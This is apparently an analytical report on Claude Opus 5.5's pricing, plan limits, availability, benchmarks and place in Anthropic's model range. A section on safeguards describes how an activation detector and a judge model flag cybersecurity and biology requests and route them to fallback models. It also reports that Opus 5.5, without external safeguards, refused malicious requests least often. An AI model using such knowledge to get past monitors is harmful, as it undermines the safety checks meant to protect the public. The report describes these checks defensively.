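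A company that already buys its computing from one of these providers may prefer to use Claude there, under its existing contract and security controls. But it should first check the features and prices. Anthropic mentions fast mode only for its own services, and its 10% surcharge for US-only processing applies to customers who buy directly. A cloud provider may charge differently by region.

GitHub added the model to Copilot, its programming assistant, on September 22, the day of the launch, and said the rollout would be gradual. Users can select it in Visual Studio Code, Visual Studio, JetBrains programs, Xcode and Eclipse, and on GitHub's website, in its mobile apps and on the command line. In companies, new models are normally on by default, but an administrator can disable them.

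GitHub's list of plans with Opus 5.5 does not include the cheaper Copilot Pro plan. Copilot Pro is on the list for Sonnet 5.5, which GitHub (2026) added six days later, so a Copilot Pro user who wants a Claude 5.5 model has to choose Sonnet or move to a higher plan. GitHub charges the provider's list price for usage, so the price cuts also apply to Copilot customers.

GitHub also notes that Opus 5.5 watermarks the text it writes, and says the watermark doesn't affect the text's meaning or quality or increase the number of tokens billed.

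Developers who move from Opus 5 may have to change their software, wherever they use the model. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Migration* (2026) lists four kinds of request that worked on Opus 5 and now return an error. Two of them are turning thinking off and forcing the model to call a tool. Some programs force a tool call to make sure they get an answer in a fixed format, and their developers will have to change more than the model's name to switch.

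### Was it more widely available than Opus 5?

Wider cloud availability is probably not new to Opus 5.5. Kanchwala lists "wider availability across major cloud platforms" among the model's new features, but when Anthropic launched Opus 5 in July, it described that model as available the same day on all platforms.

Opus 5 was also available in Copilot weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. When GitHub retired Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at the end of August, it recommended Opus 5 as one of the replacements (GitHub, 2026).

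The only possible new provider is Microsoft. Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google as providers of Opus 5, but not Microsoft, which it does list for some OpenAI models. Microsoft's absence is weak evidence that it didn't offer Opus 5, because the list may cover only services the company tests. That reading also conflicts with Anthropic's "all platforms". Kanchwala's phrase more likely means that the model is widely available than that it is available in more places than before.

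### What subscribers got

At launch, Anthropic raised the five-hour usage limits on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans without changing subscription fees. These limits cap how much a subscriber can use Claude in a five-hour period, and a separate weekly limit also applies. Oberoi's report doesn't give the size of the increase.

Paying subscribers also received one usage reset, which they could save until they needed it. *Claude Opus 5.5 登場* (Pseric, 2026) gives the reset's expiry date as October 23, a month after the launch. A reset is most useful to someone who has just reached their usage limit and would otherwise wait a long time.

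The lower default effort should also make the limits last longer for most people who keep the default settings, since the model uses fewer tokens on each task. Claude Code users can still raise the effort for a difficult job.

Anthropic's current list of plans for Opus 5.5 includes Ultra but not the free plan. Oberoi's launch-day list of plans with higher limits doesn't include Ultra, so Anthropic may have introduced it later.

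The launch changed more for Pro subscribers than for those on the more expensive plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers can use Fable models only by buying usage credits, a pay-as-you-go supplement.

| Plan | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Not listed | Not available |
| Pro and standard Team seats | Available | Only with usage credits |
| Max, Ultra and premium Team seats | Available | Included, for up to half of the weekly limit |
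| Usage-based Enterprise | Available | Billed at API rates |

Opus 5.5 gave Pro subscribers a model that, according to Anthropic, matches Fable 5.1 on most work, without paying Fable's token prices. Max subscribers already had Fable 5.1, but only for half of their weekly limit, and Fable models use up that limit faster than other Claude models. They could now move much of that work to Opus 5.5.

### Why a token price cut doesn't reach subscribers directly

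If a typical job costs $10 on Opus 5 and $6 on Opus 5.5, a developer who pays by the token can run 100 jobs on a monthly budget of $600 instead of 60. A subscriber pays the same fee as before and can run more jobs only if each one uses less of the plan's limit, or if Anthropic raises the limit.

Anthropic doesn't publish the formula that determines how much of a subscriber's limit each job uses. If the formula follows list prices, the subscriber could also run 67% more jobs. If it counts every token equally, and Opus 5.5 uses 10% fewer tokens, the subscriber could run only 11% more. paddo quotes an Anthropic help page suggesting that cached text counts for less than new text, but notes that nobody outside the company knows how much less.

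A token price cut can coincide with a worse deal for subscribers, as it did with Fable 5.1. When the model came out, Anthropic limited the advertised savings from its cheaper cache reads to usage "billed by token". Two days later, paddo found a Reddit discussion in which Max subscribers complained of using up a five-hour limit in as little as 15 to 20 minutes.

The likely cause is that Fable 5.1 produced more tokens. At max effort, it used 140 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, 1.7 times as many as Fable 5. In paddo's own work, the increase was only 22%, from 990 to 1,207 tokens per turn. Customers who paid by the token had cheaper cache reads to offset the cost of the extra output, but subscribers had no such discount unless the hidden formula included one.

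paddo counted at least six separate reports in the discussion. In the most careful one, a user emptied a five-hour limit in 16 minutes by running five subagents at high effort, and in eight minutes by running eight. paddo believes that most of the people who reported such short times had raised the effort setting.

The end of a promotion may also have caused some complaints. Anthropic raised weekly limits in Claude Code by 50% from May 13 to August 31, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. The promotion ended the day before Fable 5.1 came out, so weekly limits fell by a third just as people tried the new model. That could explain why weekly limits seemed to run out sooner, but not the complaints about five-hour limits, which the promotion didn't affect.

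Opus 5.5 came with higher five-hour limits, a benefit to subscribers that the price cuts alone did not guarantee. People who work in short, intense sessions gain the most. Subscribers who regularly reach the weekly limit gain less, because a higher five-hour limit by itself only lets them use the same weekly amount sooner.

Anthropic can also change limits for reasons unrelated to token prices. In May 2026 it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits for the same four groups of subscribers. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* attributes the increase to new computing capacity.

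Subscribers who set Opus 5.5 to max effort could hit their usage limit quickly, as they did with Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 writes much more at that setting than Opus 5 did, so its lower price per token may not make the limit last longer.

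## Where does Opus 5.5 stand in Anthropic's range?

Opus 5.5 costs more than Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models and less than its Fable models. At launch it was probably the best model Anthropic sold to the general public, since it matched or beat Fable 5.1 on most tests. On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scores higher than Opus 5.5 on almost every published test but costs twice as much for both input and output. Anthropic still recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work.

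### The range in September 2026

The table shows the range at the end of September, with prices from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5* and the company's page for Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Input / output | What Anthropic recommends it for | Who can buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | Large volumes of requests where cost matters most | General public |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | Well-defined everyday tasks, bug fixes, documents, slides and spreadsheets | General public |
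| Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | Complex work that needs careful judgment | General public |
| Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | The most ambitious coding, knowledge work and research | General public |
| Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Cybersecurity and life sciences | Verified organizations |

The Haiku description is Anthropic's description of Haiku 5.5, which replaced Haiku 4.5 in October. By September, Haiku 4.5 was almost a year old and accepted only 200,000 tokens at a time, compared with a million for the other models. Its knowledge cutoff was February 2025.

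When Opus 5.5 came out, the current Sonnet model was still Sonnet 5, which had the same input and output prices as Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic had planned to raise them to $3 and $15 on September 1, but in August it made the introductory prices permanent. At the higher prices, Sonnet would have cost three-quarters as much as Opus 5.5 instead of half.

### Fable, Mythos and the verification programs

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model at the same price, with different safeguards. Fable's safeguards block some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research, according to TechSpot, while Mythos has fewer of these restrictions. Anthropic has offered two versions in this way since June, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the model's advanced capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost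 structures and safeguards* (2026).

Organizations apply for access to Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program if they do security work, or the Life Sciences Verification Program if they do life sciences research. Ordinary customers can't get access by paying more.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security teams apply for advanced cyber capabilities on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos. A verified team can therefore use Opus 5.5 with fewer restrictions at $4 and $20, instead of paying $10 and $50 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 may also be the better model, since it outscored Mythos 5.1 on the tests described earlier when run without safeguards. However, the version that verified teams receive may keep some safeguards, so those scores are only a rough guide.

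Most customers will choose between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 on price and performance, while Mythos 5.1 also requires permission. Data retention can matter too, because by default Anthropic keeps data sent to Fable models for 30 days to monitor for misuse, though some customers qualify for an exemption. Anthropic set no such requirement for general access to Opus 5, and its product page for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention one. A company whose contracts forbid suppliers from keeping its data may prefer Opus for that reason alone.

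### Why Opus 5.5 has stricter safeguards

Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is the first Opus model to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's in cybersecurity, biology and distillation. Competitors can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its output.

Opus 5.5 has stronger safeguards mainly because it is more capable than earlier Opus models in risky fields. In July, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding security weaknesses in software, but it was far behind at turning them into working attacks and also behind in biology research. Anthropic could therefore give Opus 5 lighter safeguards and still keep the most dangerous capabilities for vetted users. Opus 5.5, however, matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in its system card. With light safeguards, it would have given the general public roughly the capabilities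 that Anthropic had restricted to vetted organizations three weeks earlier.

The system card gives another reason for strong external checks. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a programming and computer-use agent without the additional safeguards it applies to the public version. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. The public version therefore depends more on those external safeguards to stop such requests.

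Opus 5.5 has the same cybersecurity rules as Opus 5. Both models may look for weaknesses in source code, for example, but may not scan compiled programs for weaknesses or write exploits. Anthropic enforces the rules more strictly for Opus 5.5. It describes the new safeguards as about as hard to get around as Fable 5.1's, and has temporarily made them more cautious while it works to reduce false alarms. A security engineer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore see more legitimate requests flagged.

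Anthropic's documents give different impressions of how much Opus 5's safeguards differed from Fable 5's. In the launch post for Opus 5, the company expected Opus 5's cybersecurity checks to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In a summary of Opus 5's safety tests, it wrote that the safeguards were the same as Fable 5's except that they allowed searches of source code for weaknesses. Both statements can be true if such searches caused most of the interventions on Fable 5.

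The change is clearer in biology, where Opus 5 had safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8, while Opus 5.5 has the expanded set that Anthropic uses for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as potentially able to help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new kinds.

The protection against distillation also responds to a practical problem. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August researchers decoded 315,320 blocks of thinking from public records of agents running on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. A model's reasoning is useful training material for a competitor, and these blocks also contained passwords and API keys.

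### What happens when the safeguards flag a request

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes the checks on Opus 5. A small detector examines the model's internal activity on every request. If it finds something suspicious, a second model judges the input and output. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and material from connected tools. An agent that opens a file containing attack code could trigger them even if the user asked an innocent question.

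In most Claude apps, the fallback to another model is automatic, and the replacement depends on the field.

| Original model | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 | Same safeguards as Sonnet 5 |

On Opus 5.5, requests about developing the most advanced language models also go to Opus 5. API customers have to set up fallbacks themselves; otherwise, flagged requests are blocked.

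A biologist who moves from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 loses little when a flagged question falls back, because Opus 5 still answers it. A security engineer can lose more, because a request that Opus 5 would have answered may now go to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic doesn't specify on its product pages for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 which model's price applies after a fallback. The fallback models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, both cost $5 for input and $25 for output. If Anthropic charges their rates, a flagged request costs 25% more than an ordinary one on Opus 5.5 and 37.5% less than an ordinary one on Fable 5.2, ignoring caching.

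The cache could matter more than that difference, because the replacement can't reuse the stored history of a long job. Reading 500,000 tokens from the cache costs 10 cents on Opus 5.5, while writing them to Opus 5's five-minute cache costs about $3.13 at list price. Customers who run long agent jobs in security or biology should check how Anthropic bills fallbacks before estimating their costs.

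Fallbacks probably also lowered Opus 5.5's benchmark scores, according to Anthropic. For example, if the safeguards flag 10 tasks in a 100-task test, and the replacement model solves two of them where Opus 5.5 would have solved six, the published score is four points lower than Opus 5.5 would have earned on its own. The score is still accurate for customers who use the model with the same safeguards.

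AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, was stricter. The software company Zapier ran it without fallbacks and counted every intervention as a failure, which in the same example would lower the score by six points instead of four. Opus 5.5's AutomationBench score is therefore lower than what its users would get in practice. The three cybersecurity and protein-design results that Anthropic published in November came from Opus 5.5 running without safeguards, so customers without special access can't expect to match them.

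### How a cheaper model caught up in three weeks

Anthropic had done something similar in July, when it launched Opus 5 as a model that came close to Fable 5 at half the price. It had released Fable 5 about six weeks earlier, in June, at twice the price of its Opus models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Penn, speaking for Anthropic, defended Fable 5's price by arguing that a more intelligent model could have a "lower overall cost per task".

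Outside tests supported the claim about performance but showed a smaller saving. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5 a score of 61 at $2.03 per task and Fable 5 a score of 60 at $2.75. Opus 5 was 26% cheaper per task, although its tokens cost half as much as Fable 5's.

Anthropic claimed that Opus 5.5 matched the Fable model on most work, whereas it had claimed only that Opus 5 came close. The gap in input and output prices grew from 50% to 60%, and Opus 5.5 and the Fable model were released only three weeks apart. Opus 5.5 also caught up in cybersecurity, where Opus 5 had remained behind.

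One explanation is that the names Opus and Fable indicate price levels, not a fixed order of ability. Fable 5.1 was an update to the model Anthropic had released in June, while Opus 5.5 was the first model in a new family. If Anthropic's training methods improved in between, a model that is cheaper to run could outperform an older, more expensive one. Sonnet 5.5 fits this pattern, because it scored higher than Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 at half the input and output price. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes or running costs, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lower price is due to efficiency and how much to competition.

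Anthropic also had reasons to release Fable 5.1 before Opus 5.5 was ready. Developers had complained that the safeguards on its models interrupted too much legitimate work. Axios reports that Fable 5.1 came with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Fable 5.1 also had cheaper cache reads, and it reached customers before OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

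After September 22, new customers had little reason to choose Fable 5.1. It was still a reasonable choice for jobs lasting more than half a day, for which nobody had published a direct comparison, and for the few kinds of work on which it led third-party rankings. Teams that had already tested their software thoroughly on Fable 5.1 might also have preferred not to repeat the tests.

Penn's argument about cost per task also still had some merit, since Fable 5.1 cost less per program than Opus 5.5 on ProgramBench. But Fable 5.1's work there was less accurate, so it was the cheaper choice only for customers who could accept that.

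### The range in December 2026

Anthropic updated the rest of its range between September 28 and November 9. Opus 5.5 is now the oldest of its main models, at less than eleven weeks old.

| Model | Released | Input | Output | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | October 7 | $0.10 | $0.50 | – |
| Haiku 5.5, above 100,000 tokens | October 7 | $0.50 | $2.50 | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 |
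| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.20 |

Mythos 5.2 is the current Mythos model. Like its predecessor, it costs the same as the matching Fable model and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic still offers Mythos 5.1 to verified organizations and won't retire it before September 2027.

**Sonnet 5.5** is the closest alternative below Opus 5.5. The two effectively tied on GDPval-AA, the test of professional work, where Sonnet scored 1,844 and Opus scored 1,846. Sonnet scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 70.6% to Opus's 66.4%, but that lead could be due to chance if the two models have similar standard errors. Anthropic says Opus is still clearly stronger at open-ended work that requires sustained judgment, which these tests may not measure well.

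Sonnet 5.5's cache reads originally cost $0.20, the same as on Opus 5.5. Anthropic halved that price on October 7 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*). The agent session with 10 million cache reads costs $6.70 on Opus 5.5. If it used the same number of tokens on Sonnet 5.5, it would have cost $4.35 before the cut and would cost $3.35 now.

Sonnet 5.5 is now half the price of Opus 5.5 for every kind of token, so it saves money unless it uses more than twice as many. It may well use more tokens at the default settings, because Sonnet 5.5 starts at high effort and Opus 5.5 at medium. On Opus 5, going from medium to high raised the cost per task by 65%. If the increase is the same for Sonnet 5.5, and the two models use the same number of tokens at the same setting, Sonnet would be only about 18% cheaper at the defaults. Customers who choose it to save money should try it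 at medium effort too.

**Haiku 5.5** suits the short, simple calls that can cost more on Opus 5.5 than they did on Opus 5. *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists summaries, classification and customer support among its uses. Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much per token as Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, which Anthropic says made up about 90% of earlier Haiku requests.

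Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that a long prompt contained about 1.25 times as many tokens on Haiku 5.5 as on Haiku 4.5. At that ratio, the saving on the same text falls from 90% to 87.5%, or from 50% to 37.5% above 100,000 tokens.

Developers can't turn thinking off on Haiku 5.5 either, but at its prices the thinking tokens add little cost. If both models used the same number of tokens, sorting 1,000 emails with 200 thinking tokens each would cost $8.40 on Opus 5.5 and 21 cents on Haiku 5.5.

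### Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5?

Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for input, output and cache writes, while cache reads cost the same on both. The agent session that costs $6.70 on Opus 5.5 would cost $11.40 on Fable 5.2, down from $14.25 on Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 is 41% cheaper than Fable 5.2 for that session if both models use the same number of tokens.

The next table shows the scores Anthropic published in November. The models ran at their highest available effort, except where noted.

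| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo Sim (robot control) | 64.9% | 39.4% | +25.5 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% (high) | 21.3% | +20.0 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | +15.9 |
| WANDR (search) | 82.1% | 72.3% | +9.8 |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 73.4% | 64.4% | +9.0 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 42.5% | +8.9 |
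| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 62.3% | +7.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% | +6.5 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, criteria met | 66.1% | 61.2% | +4.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1% (xhigh) | 45.5% | +3.6 |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 87.2% | +2.1 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1, Elo | 1,785 | 1,800 | −15 |

Fable 5.2's largest leads over Opus 5.5 are in robotics, freelance projects and scientific research. The two models differ little in computer use and on FrontierCode, and Opus 5.5 leads slightly in the head-to-head ranking of office work. These results broadly fit Anthropic's advice to use Fable 5.2 for ambitious technical work and Opus 5.5 for everyday jobs.

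Fable 5.2 may be worth its higher price on tasks where it succeeds much more often than Opus 5.5. It completed 1.9 times as many of the freelance projects, so it could cost up to 1.9 times as much per attempt without costing more per finished project.

The effort setting can matter more than the choice of model. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's system card for the new models. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 at high effort cost $6.72 per task, while Opus 5.5 at max effort cost $12.82 for almost the same score. Given the two models' prices, Fable must have used about a quarter to a half as many tokens, assuming all kinds of tokens fell in the same proportion. At max effort, however, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at xhigh.

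The comparison is somewhat unfair to Opus 5.5, which cost almost five times as much at max effort as at medium on Artificial Analysis' index. At high effort, it might come close to the same FrontierCode score for much less than $12.82. But a customer about to raise Opus 5.5 to max should also try Fable 5.2 at high.

Fable 5.2 is probably much more expensive than Opus 5.5 when both run at max effort. The software directory TrustList, in *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), reports that Artificial Analysis gave the model 65 on its Intelligence Index at $26.54 per task. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task in October. If both results come from the same version of the index, Fable 5.2 scored seven points higher at 2.6 times the cost. The difference in token prices doesn't fully explain the higher cost, so Fable 5.2 must also have used more tokens. TrustList's figures are second-hand and don't include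 the effort setting, so this estimate is less reliable than the FrontierCode costs.

Customers can also combine the two. Franzen describes having a cheaper model do the work and ask Fable for advice when it gets stuck. If Opus 5.5 ran the $6.70 agent session and consulted Fable 5.2 five times, sending 20,000 new tokens and receiving 2,000 each time, the advice would add $1.20. The total would be $7.90, compared with $11.40 if Fable did everything. The saving would shrink if Fable needed to read much more of the history to give useful advice.

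Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs the same as Fable 5.2 at ordinary speed, $8 for input and $40 for output. A programmer with that budget can choose between quicker answers from Opus and probably better ones from Fable.

### Competitors' prices

OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, about an hour after Opus 5.5 came out. Willison (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war*, listed their prices alongside those of other companies. The table combines that September list with Anthropic's current prices.

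| Model | Company | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
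| Haiku 5.5, up to 100,000 tokens | Anthropic | $0.10 | – | $0.50 |

Anthropic's 20% cut gave Opus 5.5 the same input and output prices as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replaced that model the same day with GPT-6 Sol, which costs half as much. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed its lower prices to more efficient computing and caching. GPT-6 Sol is a mid-range model, though, and its price is closer to Sonnet's than to Opus's.

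Anthropic undercut OpenAI at the top of its range. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, puts Fable 5.2's prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, a gap that applies to input and output. For cached input, the gap is 80% at Astra's September price, so long agent jobs could be much cheaper on Fable 5.2 if the two models use similar numbers of tokens.

At the bottom of Anthropic's range, Haiku 5.5 has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Luna up to 100,000 tokens and, according to Willison, higher reported benchmark scores. Above 100,000 tokens, Haiku costs five times as much as Luna, whose price doesn't rise until 272,000 tokens.
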